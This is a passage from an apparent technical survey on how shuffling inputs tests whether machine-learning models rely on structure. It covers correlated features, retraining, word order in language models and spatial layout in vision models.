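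In a simulation with eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the correlated pair. The median p-value for the independent inputs was well above 0.5. The test also detected the relationship between a sine and cosine of the same angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were ambiguous, but shuffling hardly overstated importance at that level.

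As the number of inputs grows, all distances become similar, and the test lost its ability to detect dependence in simulations with up to 250 inputs. Foote and Krizanc therefore compress the data to a few variables first. A sentence or an image consists of thousands of numbers, and a neural network has no leaves, so the test can't be used directly in most experiments on structure.

Hooker and colleagues recommend four ways to avoid extrapolation. Two retrain the model, either after deleting the input or after shuffling it (permute-and-relearn). The other two replace the input with values that are plausible given the other inputs, and either keep the original model (conditional permutation) or train a new one (condition-and-relearn).

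In their simulations, all four gave the same ranking apart from random variation. They consider condition-and-relearn the best, because even retraining on ordinary shuffles can mislead. They showed this by adding useless inputs that were correlated with useful ones, then running a significance test that should have classified the useless inputs as useful about 5% of the time. The rate was well above 5% in many settings with permute-and-relearn, but stayed close to 5% with conditional replacements.

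Generating plausible replacements is difficult. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each input from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They first convert the values to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the replacements within the range of the real data. On the ten-input problem with a correlation of 0.9, the true importance of each correlated input under this kind of restriction is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent. The restricted shuffle came close to the true values for linear models and neural networks, but its results varied more for forests. In this rerun, unrestricted shuffling exaggerated the importance of the correlated inputs for forests but hardly did so for neural networks, unlike in the original experiment. The amount of exaggeration evidently varies even between networks trained on the same task.

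On real data, restricted and unrestricted shuffling could give very different results. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. Unrestricted shuffling of one variable, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. Losing the information in one variable could hardly explain that. The restricted shuffle raised the error by only about 0.72, but a second method of generating plausible values raised it by 54, so the result depends heavily on the choice of restriction.

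Restriction also changes what the test measures. In the toy dataset, only one value of $s$ is plausible for a given $c$, namely the value it already has. A conditional shuffle changes nothing, and even the classifier with weights (0, 1), which uses only $s$, keeps its perfect accuracy. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the general formula for a linear model with two standardised inputs. If an input has weight $\beta$ and its correlation with the other is $\rho$, its conditional importance is proportional to

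$$\beta^2(1 - \rho^2),$$

which approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1, however large the weight. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimate as serious as extrapolation. Their alternative adds up the effects of many small changes to an input, each made close to a real example.

The same trade-off arises with word order. A shuffle restricted to plausible sentences can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog" and test whether a model distinguishes them. It leaves "the dog chewed the bone" unchanged because "the bone chewed the dog" is implausible. This avoids making the model extrapolate, but the test then can't detect whether the model uses the word order of that sentence.

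Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies understate the importance of correlated inputs. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle the correlated inputs together and retrain. In the toy dataset, this lowers accuracy to 50%, which shows that the two inputs jointly carry all the information, even though neither is needed when the other is present.

### The limit of retraining

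Retraining solves the extrapolation problem, but it tests a new model instead of the one under investigation. The toy classifier with weights (0, 1) depends entirely on $s$, yet a classifier retrained with $s$ shuffled scores 100% by using $c$. Zhu and Apley therefore argue against refitting when the aim is to interpret a given model.

This problem has distorted evaluations of methods that explain which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. Researchers delete the parts that a method ranks highest, retrain the classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. On this test, many well-founded methods look no better than random deletion. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this result on three image datasets and attributes it to information that survives the deletion, including parts of the image that the original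 classifier had counted as evidence against the label. The retrained classifier learns to use what is left, so its accuracy stays high even if the explanation correctly identified what the original classifier had used.

One of their solutions is to freeze all but the last layer of the original network and retrain only that layer. The network can then adapt somewhat to the altered inputs, but it can't build a new way of processing them. In the toy example, accuracy would stay at 50% if the frozen layers pass on only $s$. This is a compromise, since a network that can adapt so little may still suffer from extrapolation.

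A small change to the training data can change what a model learns. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves that, for a simple model that can learn either a shortcut or a more complicated rule, deleting an arbitrarily small part of the data can make the retrained model learn a feature that the original lacked. The proof only covers deleted examples, but scrambling the structure of every example changes the data much more.

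### Reading the two tests together

A test-time shuffle and a retrained shuffle are more informative together because they have different weaknesses. The least intuitive combination is when accuracy holds at test time but falls after retraining. If the original model does equally well on shuffled inputs, its weights are already a good solution to the shuffled task, so those inputs must contain enough information. Retraining didn't find that solution, perhaps because intact structure had made the content easier to learn from, or because the two training runs differed by chance.

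In the table, "holds" means that the change in accuracy is within a margin chosen in advance, and "falls" means that accuracy drops by too much to be noise. The readings assume that the shuffle removed the structure, but it may not have, because traces of word order can survive a shuffle and image tokens can contain information about their positions.

| Test-time shuffle | Retrained shuffle | What the results support | What remains possible |
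|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The original's accuracy does not depend on the structure, and models of this kind can do the task without it | Hidden use, as with weights (0.6, 0.4); a few test items that do need the structure |
| Falls | Holds | The original responds to the structure, but a new model can do as well without it | Real reliance on redundant structure, as with weights (0, 1); extrapolation; harm from false information |
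| Falls | Falls | The original responds to the structure, and models of this kind do better with it | A stronger model might manage from content alone; extrapolation may exaggerate the test-time fall |
| Holds | Falls | The task can be done without the structure, but training on shuffled data did not find the solution | Structure that helps during training only; chance differences between runs; hidden use by the original |

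## Do language models need words in their order?

Language models do surprisingly well on many standard tests even when the words are shuffled. Researchers noticed this soon after models outscored people on GLUE, a collection of nine tests of English. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took three models of the BERT family, which had already learned from a large body of text (pretraining), and trained them further on one GLUE task at a time (fine-tuning). They kept only test examples that a model classified correctly, with equal numbers of each of the two possible answers, and shuffled the words of one sentence per example. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would score 50%.

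| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 1% |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 51% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 83.2% | 66% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 68% |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 68% |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 79% |

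Pham and colleagues emphasise that 76% to 89% of answers stayed the same after shuffling on every task except CoLA. Guessing would match half of the original answers, so the share retained above chance is much lower. Every example was answered correctly before shuffling, so the drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that changed.

CoLA is a positive control. The models labelled nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical, which is correct for the shuffled sentence but differs from the original label in half of the examples. Models with the same design and pretraining therefore do react to scrambled words when the task depends on word order.

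On the other tasks, the models could get much of the answer from individual words. In SST-2, the sentiment of one important word predicted the label of the whole review at least 60% of the time. In tasks with two texts, parts of the network matched similar words across the texts, regardless of their position. Pham and colleagues also tried swapping just two nouns, which turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Such a sentence is still grammatical but often means something else. The QQP models, which judge whether two questions mean the same thing, still gave the same answer 87% of the time.

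### Counting the permutations a model accepts

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, ran a larger test on a single task. They trained several models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). Then they shuffled both sentences of each test pair in 100 ways, never leaving a word in its original place. The table gives their measures for the large version of RoBERTa, an improved BERT. This model labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. The comparison is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words but not their order.

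| Measure | Definition | RoBERTa | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Omega_{\max}$ | Share of pairs for which at least one shuffle gets the correct label | 98.7% | Equal to its accuracy |
| $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ | Share of pairs for which more than a third of the shuffles do | 79.4% | Equal to its accuracy |
| $P_c$ | Average share of shuffles labelled correctly, for pairs the model originally got right | 70.7% | 100% |
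| $P_f$ | The same average for pairs it originally got wrong, if at least one shuffle succeeded | 38.3% | 0% |

The 98.7% is not very informative, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random for each shuffle would almost certainly get at least one of 100 shuffles right. Sinha and colleagues show that RoBERTa was not picking at random, since it was highly confident in its correct labels for shuffled pairs. Still, $P_c$ is a better guide to how much shuffling matters. Together with $P_f$, it implies an accuracy of about 67% on a randomly chosen shuffle. The model therefore keeps about 59% of its original above-chance accuracy, which is within the range that Pham and colleagues found on GLUE.

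RoBERTa's answers changed with the word order, so it was not a bag-of-words model. Some older designs came closer to being one. InferSent, which uses a recurrent network, had a $P_c$ of 84.2% on the same data, even though it reads a sentence word by word. RoBERTa gave similar results on a Chinese dataset, with a $P_c$ of 72.6%.

Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right, where guessing would give 33%. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected shuffles that it labelled correctly. RoBERTa had got half of the original pairs right, so with unselected shuffles of the same mix it would have scored about $(70.7 + 38.3)/2 = 54.5\%$, which is between the two experts' scores.

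Such results could mean that the models had never learned to use word order, or only that these tasks seldom require it. Testing models on predicting a hidden word, the task on which models like BERT are pretrained, helps to distinguish these explanations. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb per sentence and had two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, predict it. Scrambling the whole sentence, including the position of the gap, cut mBERT's accuracy in English from 21.9% to 1.6%. Across five languages and both models, accuracy fell by 91% to 98% of its original value. It fell just as much in Russian, where word endings mark who does what.

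The scrambled sentences were also ungrammatical, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of this from the effect of losing word order. But smaller changes also greatly reduced accuracy. When they swapped words with others that depend on them grammatically, such as a verb with its subject, mBERT's accuracy in English fell to 6.0%. These models clearly depend on word order in the task they were built for, so their steadiness on GLUE largely reflects how little GLUE tests word order.

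### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

The models in these tests had all learned from ordinary text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, scrambled the pretraining text instead. They trained copies of the smaller version of RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. For the main copy, they reordered the words of every sentence so that no word kept its place. They also trained copies on sentences scrambled in chunks of two, three or four words, on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, and, with position embeddings removed from the model, on natural text. They then fine-tuned every copy on unscrambled examples.

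On GLUE (excluding CoLA, where results varied enormously between training runs) and one further test, the copy pretrained on fully scrambled sentences scored on average only 3.3 points below the copy pretrained on natural text. When the scrambling kept four-word chunks intact, the gap was 1.3 points. When words were drawn at random from the whole corpus, it was 18 points, so which words appeared together mattered much more than their order. Sinha and colleagues concluded that this kind of pretraining succeeds mostly because models learn which words occur together, not because they learn grammar.

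They did not conclude that the finished models ignored word order, and one of their results shows that the models used it. PAWS, the further test, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, often because someone has swapped two of them, and the model must decide whether the sentences mean the same. The scrambled copy scored 89.7%, against 94.5% for the natural one. The copy without position embeddings scored 57.2%, barely above the 56.6% of a network with no pretraining. That copy had seen natural sentences and could learn which words occur together, but it had no way to tell their order. The scrambled copy's advantage over it must therefore come from using word order, which the scrambled copy could learn from the unscrambled fine-tuning examples.

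Sinha and colleagues checked this by scrambling the fine-tuning examples as well. Accuracy on normal sentences then fell noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI. Their main experiment was in effect a retrained shuffle of pretraining only, and fine-tuning on normal sentences restored some of the word-order information.

Without fine-tuning, the scrambled copy did badly on grammar. In one test, the model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The natural copy chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the scrambled one 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was much smaller in a more common kind of test, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the model's vectors. On one standard dataset, a probe recovered 87.0% of the links from the natural copy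 and 79.4% from the scrambled one. But it also recovered 80.1% from the copy pretrained on random words, which had no grammar to learn from, so the probe can evidently learn much of the grammar from its own training.

### What the shuffle left intact

Position embeddings helped a surprising amount, given that the pretraining text had no natural order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the released models and found that the scrambled text still contained information about order.

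Most of it arose because Sinha and colleagues scrambled whole words before splitting the less common ones into several tokens, as RoBERTa requires. If "marmalade" is split into "mar", "mal" and "ade", for example, the three pieces always stay together and in order. A model predicting a hidden "mal" does better if it looks at the tokens immediately before and after, so it can learn which positions are adjacent even though the neighbouring words are random.

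Shuffling also preserves some pairs of neighbouring words by chance, especially in short sentences. "Dog bites man" has only two reorderings in which every word moves, "bites man dog" and "man dog bites", and each keeps one of the original pairs.

A weaker clue remains even when the scrambling comes after the split. Sentence length is related to vocabulary, because different kinds of text have sentences of different lengths and some words, such as "thank", tend to occur in set phrases. A token in fortieth place can only come from a long sentence, so the words that typically appear there differ from those in third place. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training very small models on random words. The learned embeddings of different positions became systematically related only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies. The experiment shows that the clues exist, but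 the models were too small for fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much the clues contributed to the GLUE scores.

Ravishankar and colleagues also trained probes to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probes were right 80.4% of the time using vectors from the natural model, 71.8% using the scrambled one and 50.2% using the one without position embeddings. The scrambled model's result doesn't by itself show that it learned about order, because its input includes each word's true position when it processes a normal sentence, and some trace of that could reach the final vectors anyway. The model's tendency to attend to adjacent tokens, even in its lowest layer, is stronger evidence.

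A further experiment limits the claim that a model can learn all the word order it needs in fine-tuning. Ravishankar and colleagues gave the model without position embeddings a new set just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. It improved only on MNLI, where using random noise instead of the embeddings also helped slightly. Fine-tuning seems able to teach a model to use word order only if pretraining has already taught it to use positions, as pretraining on scrambled text apparently had.

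They also tried harder tasks. An example in the style of the Winograd schemas (WSC) is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The task is to identify who "he" is. Both names fit the topic equally well, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom, which English indicates by word order. The table compares such tasks with some of the earlier ones.

| Task | Natural text | Scrambled sentences | No position embeddings |
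|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set like WSC) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the two reading tasks, which use a related measure called F1. On WSC, the scrambled model did no better than the one given no information about word order. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, its margin above chance was only 44% of the natural model's. Two of the tasks with the largest differences are WinoGrande and ReCoRD, whose creators had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

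A model's knowledge of the world may depend less on word order. Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order and World Knowledge*, tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the United States". Pretraining on scrambled text changed performance only slightly, and sometimes improved it.

### Ignoring order or repairing it

A model can answer correctly from scrambled words in two ways. It may ignore order and give the same answer for every arrangement of the same words, or it may infer the probable original order from the words and use that.

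A model that ignores word order can't distinguish "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" from "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", but a model that reconstructs word order can if it receives the sentences intact. If it receives the words scrambled, it will presumably reconstruct the likelier sentence, in which the cat does the chasing, and be wrong whenever the original was the other one. Most sentences describe likely events, so accuracy on scrambled text alone can't show which kind of model one has.

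Language models can often be used to recover the original order of shuffled words. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, used GPT-2 to search for the most probable order of a set of words. In one test, they took passages of 50 tokens and treated the order of the last seven as unknown. Seven tokens have only 5,040 possible orders, few enough to try them all. GPT-2 gave the true order the highest probability 83% of the time. The passages came from a re-collected version of GPT-2's training data, so the figure may be somewhat too high for new text.

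GPT-2 also hardly needed to be given the order of the last seven tokens to predict the next one. It was right 38.1% of the time with the order intact. Without it, GPT-2 was right 36.3% of the time if Whitammer and colleagues weighted each possible order by its probability, but only 14.3% if they treated all orders as equally likely. The words were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from reconstructing the order before using it.

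Whole sentences have too many possible orders to try them all, so they wrote a search program that starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new arrangement if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability, and stops when it finds no more improvements. They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary GLUE examples and then tested it on scrambled sentences, with and without first using the program to reorder them.

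On MNLI, BERT scored 83.7% on the original sentences, 65.5% on scrambled ones and 79.4% on repaired ones. On RTE, the repair restored the score to the original 64.8%. CoLA was an exception, as one would expect, because many of its original sentences are ungrammatical and a program that looks for the most probable order tends to correct them.

BERT lost 18 points on scrambled MNLI sentences, which is evidence that it does not ignore word order, although some of the loss may be because scrambled text is unfamiliar. The program recovered 14 of those points, so BERT was not fully repairing the order by itself. If it had been, the program would have made little difference. The recovery also shows that MNLI requires very little information from word order, because the repaired sentences contain no information beyond the words and what GPT-2 had learned about English.

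The inferred order can be badly wrong, though. The program turned a Wikipedia sentence about an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao's. Three people compared 250 original sentences with their reconstructions, all without punctuation. They judged that more than half of the reconstructions had the same or a similar meaning for sentences of fewer than 20 words, but the share dropped sharply for longer ones.

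Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this in their study of scrambled pretraining. They argued that even if a model learned to unscramble sentences, it would learn only the most likely order, while syntax concerns the order a sentence actually has. In the example of Mao, Marx and Lenin, the order determines whether the sentence is true.

In the experiments with 100 shuffles per pair, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, accepted a shuffle more often if the words had the kinds of neighbours they usually have, such as a noun next to an adjective. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model may be imperfectly reconstructing the original sentence, but the correlation would also arise if it just handled familiar-looking fragments better.

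### Large models

Recent language models tolerate some kinds of scrambling well. Many write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected such reasoning from three models, altered it, and gave it back to the model that had written it. The question was unchanged, and the model had to answer without reasoning again. The table lists the accuracy of OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, in that order.

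| Reasoning supplied | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 / 91 / 89% | 56 / 50 / 63% | 58 / 71 / 79% |
| Lines shuffled | 78 / 91 / 90% | 46 / 43 / 61% | 56 / 71 / 79% |
| All words shuffled | 78 / 62 / 90% | 0 / 31 / 27% | 48 / 56 / 70% |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 0 / 3 / 3% | 15 / 21 / 21% | 22 / 39 / 47% |

Shuffling all the words in the reasoning did not lower two of the models' scores in mathematics, but it greatly lowered all three models' scores in programming. There, DeepSeek did only slightly better with its own reasoning shuffled than with random words. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that shuffling the lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point, but in programming it lowered them by between 2 and 10 points.

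The subjects differ because finished reasoning about a mathematics problem usually contains the answer, often several times, and a number such as 70 survives any shuffling of words. A program contains no such answer to find, and whether it works depends mostly on the order of its parts. When Chen and colleagues masked the answer in otherwise intact mathematical reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-OSS fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Adding a false answer three times as often as the true one did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy on word-shuffled reasoning, so the models weren't merely picking the most frequent number. But the task was still to find an answer in a text, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model could do the reasoning from scrambled steps.

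Shuffling individual tokens instead of words reduced accuracy in mathematics to between 1% and 16%. This avoids the leak that Ravishankar and colleagues found, but it also breaks up words, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of word order alone.

Large models have also learned to react to order when it carries no information. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed when parts of the input swapped places, even when those parts were just two equivalent answer options. In two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, some units respond only to normal sentences and others only to shuffled ones, according to *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). This shows that the models react to shuffling, but not that they can correct for it.

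The clearest evidence that models repair scrambled text comes from shuffling the letters within words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) compares a model's vectors for a word and for a scrambled version of it. The two vectors become more alike from layer to layer, so the model gradually recovers the word's meaning. This is fairly easy in English. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that scrambling the inner letters rarely makes two words indistinguishable, as it can with "form" and "from", and that context usually shows which word was meant. A BERT model trained on text with scrambled inner letters performed nearly as well as one trained on clean text.

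Restoring an exact order is harder. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrderProbe, a benchmark built from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one correct order, whereas a scrambled sentence often has several acceptable ones. Kang and colleagues gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the correct order and an explanation of the meaning.

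Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored 31% of the expressions. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62% but lowered one small model's score. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The twelve models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

The models often explained an expression correctly even when they could not restore its order. They did less well when the parts had little meaning of their own. A Chinese character usually means something by itself, while a Korean syllable often does not. The average model restored 25% of the expressions in simplified Chinese but only 6% of the Korean ones, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking one of the other 23 orders at random.

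## Do vision models use the layout of an image?

An image has layout at several scales. Neighbouring pixels form edges and textures, these edges and textures make up the parts of objects, and the objects have positions in the scene. A shuffle can disrupt one scale and leave the others intact, so its results depend on whether the researcher moves single pixels, square patches, or the vectors a network computes from the patches. Early tests used image classifiers, which only have to name the main object in a picture.

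### Fixed permutations of pixels

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way loses no information. If a network is less accurate when retrained on the shuffled images, this suggests that it relies on built-in assumptions about which pixels belong together.

A fully connected network should be unaffected when the same shuffle $\pi$ is applied to every image. If pixel $i$ moves to place $\pi(i)$ and its weight moves with it, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ in each first-layer unit stays the same. The random initial weights also have the same distribution for every arrangement of the pixels.

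Shuffling the pixels impairs a convolutional network because its 3 × 3 kernels then cover unrelated pixels. Applying the same kernel everywhere also no longer helps, because a pattern such as a vertical edge looks different at every location.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan trained convolutional and fully connected networks on three datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The fully connected network consisted of the last few layers of the convolutional one.

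| Images | Original: convolutional | Original: fully connected | Permuted: convolutional | Permuted: fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 88.9% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR10, the convolutional network scored almost 30 points higher than the simpler network on the original photographs, but 2 points lower on the permuted ones. Its whole advantage therefore depended on the usual arrangement of pixels. On the permuted images, it still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, because the classes remain distinguishable. It also made similar mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs.

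Accuracy also dropped considerably under a smaller disruption, in which Ivan cut the CIFAR10 images into 16 squares of 8 × 8 pixels and rearranged the squares, again by one rule for all images. More than half of the 3 × 3 windows in the first layer still fell entirely within one square, so the drop presumably occurred because deeper layers combine information from larger areas. A network with kernels that sample pixels spaced four apart reached 62% accuracy on the fully permuted images, slightly more than either network in the table.

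Other designs make narrower assumptions. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced Mixer, a network that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and has two kinds of layer. One processes each patch separately, using the same weights for all of them. The other combines information across patches and has separate weights for each location. They trained Mixer and a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, on 300 million images. Then they measured how well a simple classifier could use each network's features to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into its 1,000 classes.

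Tolstikhin and colleagues rearranged the patches of each image by one fixed rule and the pixels inside every patch by another. Mixer learned exactly as well as before, while the ResNet did much worse. Permuting the pixels across the whole image lowered Mixer's accuracy by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. Mixer doesn't depend on any particular order of the patches, or of the pixels inside a patch. But it processes all patches with the same weights, so it does depend on their having the same internal arrangement, which a permutation across the whole image breaks.

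### Moving patches and moving pixels

The vision transformer is built on the same assumption about patches. The standard version cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, turns each into a token with one shared matrix, and adds a position embedding. In *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) disrupted the layout in two ways and trained a new model on ImageNet each time. In one model they left out the position embeddings. In the others they kept the embeddings but swapped randomly chosen pairs of pixels before cutting the image into patches, using the same pairs for every image.

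| Change | Share of pixels moved | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.8% | – |
| No position embeddings | 0% | 81.2% | 1.6 |
| 100 swaps | 0.4% | 82.1% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 swaps | 4.0% | 81.9% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 swaps | 39.9% | 80.5% | 2.3 |
| 20,000 swaps | 79.7% | 77.5% | 5.3 |
| 25,000 swaps | 99.6% | 57.6% | 25.2 |

A model can classify ImageNet photographs almost as well without position embeddings, so it has little need to be told where the patches belong. Leaving out the embeddings still keeps every patch intact, with its edges and textures, so the results do not show that the layout of pixels matters sixteen times as much as the layout of patches.

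The pixel swaps remove no information, since anyone who knew the list of swaps could restore every image. The position embeddings are also still there. However, each token now contains a different mixture of pixels from all over the image, and the model has only one shared matrix to process them. The 25-point drop therefore shows how badly this design suits such images, not how much information about the label is in the arrangement of pixels.

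The pattern of the drops fits this explanation. After 20,000 swaps, about 52 of the 256 pixels in a typical patch are still in their original places, so each token contains a sparse sample of its own part of the image. After 25,000 swaps, only about one pixel per patch is still in place, and most of the drop occurs between these two points. Nguyen and colleagues also found that swaps did less damage when they were limited to nearby pixels.

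They then removed the patches and made every pixel a token with its own learned position embedding. This model had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, but it did slightly better than models with 2 × 2 patches. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one size of model scored 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with patches. On reduced ImageNet images, the largest model scored 76.9% with single pixels and 75.6% with patches.

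A fixed permutation shouldn't affect this model, just as it doesn't affect a fully connected network, because the model can learn the embeddings for the new positions just as easily. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the swaps harmed the patch-based model so much because they removed the benefit of shared weights as well as breaking up groups of neighbouring pixels. Patches remain standard because they need less computation than single pixels. A full-sized image has 50,176 pixels, and the number of pairs that attention compares grows with the square of the number of tokens.

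### Classifying a bag of patches

Shuffling an image's patches at test time can show whether a trained classifier relies on their arrangement. The transformer without position embeddings does not, because its design makes it permutation invariant. Cutting each test image along the patch boundaries and randomly rearranging the pieces would leave the model's score at exactly 81.2%.

This does not quite prove that the model ignores layout. An edge that runs off the right side of one patch continues from the left side of the patch that was originally next to it, and attention compares every patch with every other. The model could therefore infer some of the original arrangement, as people do with a jigsaw puzzle and as GPT-2 can with scrambled words.

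Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a stricter structure-blind baseline. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet that classifies an image by which small local features occur in it, without considering how they are arranged. With features of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard image, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With features of 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet, the convolutional network that had displaced hand-designed image features in computer vision. (The 87.6% is not comparable with the figures for vision transformers above, which count only the first guess.)

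ImageNet images can therefore be classified quite well from small fragments, such as a patch of fur or part of a wheel. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different way of reaching decisions. BagNet's accuracy makes this plausible but can't prove it, because an ordinary ResNet may also use shape and arrangement, even when fragments would be enough.

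Shuffling an image's patches at test time would also give results that are hard to interpret for an ordinary classifier. The shuffle creates false edges where the patches meet, which the classifier has never seen in training, so a drop in accuracy could come from these edges as well as from the loss of layout.

### Learning the layout from examples

A vision transformer usually starts training with random position embeddings. After training on ordinary images, nearby patches have similar position embeddings, although the design doesn't specify which patches are near each other.

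In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) tested whether this comes from the data. They cut CIFAR-100 images into squares, rearranged the squares by a fixed rule, and trained a transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Its accuracy was the same for every size of square, while two convolutional networks did much worse when the squares were small. In the transformer trained on the smallest squares, the positions with similar embeddings were scattered over the grid. Reversing the rule brought these positions together in compact neighbourhoods. The transformer had learned from the rearranged images which positions had originally been close together.

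They also proved that this happens in a simplified case. Each artificial image consists of patches in fixed groups, which the model is not given. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a feature whose sign, plus or minus, gives the correct label. Some patches in the other groups contain the same feature with a random sign. These patches can outnumber the informative ones, so a model that adds up the patches with fixed weights gets at least one image in eight wrong. The proof concerns a small transformer whose attention depends only on position. Ordinary training makes each position attend most strongly to the others in its group, and the model then labels almost all new images correctly.

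The same paper shows that a transformer can solve the artificial task with embeddings that do not reflect the groups at all, so a transformer that learns the groups does so because of the training process, not because the task requires it. In another experiment, the patches were pure random noise and a small convolutional network determined the labels. The transformer reached a low error, but its embeddings did not reflect the neighbourhoods that the convolutional network had used.

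### Shuffling the image tokens of a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually has three parts. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns patches of the image into vectors. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into tokens that a language model can process together with the question. LLaVA 1.5 uses 576 image tokens, which form a 24 × 24 grid and are arranged row by row, so a patch comes 24 places after the one directly above it.

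Qi and colleagues shuffled the image tokens of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 between the projector and the language model, without retraining the model. This caused the small drop on VQAv2 mentioned at the beginning, and the results on three other benchmarks were similar.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: general questions about photographs | 78.2% | 77.35% | 0.85 |
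| POPE: is a given object in the picture? | 87.3% | 87.1% | 0.2 |
| GQA: questions that combine objects, properties and relations | 61.36% | 58.62% | 2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D: includes questions about spatial relations | 56.59% | 56.26% | 0.33 |

They concluded that the model tends to treat an image as a "bag of tokens", in which order hardly matters. Most of these results are unsurprising, since whether a picture contains a dog does not depend on where the dog is. CV-Bench 2D comes closest to a positive control, but the model scored low to begin with, and the overall score does not separate out the questions that need layout.

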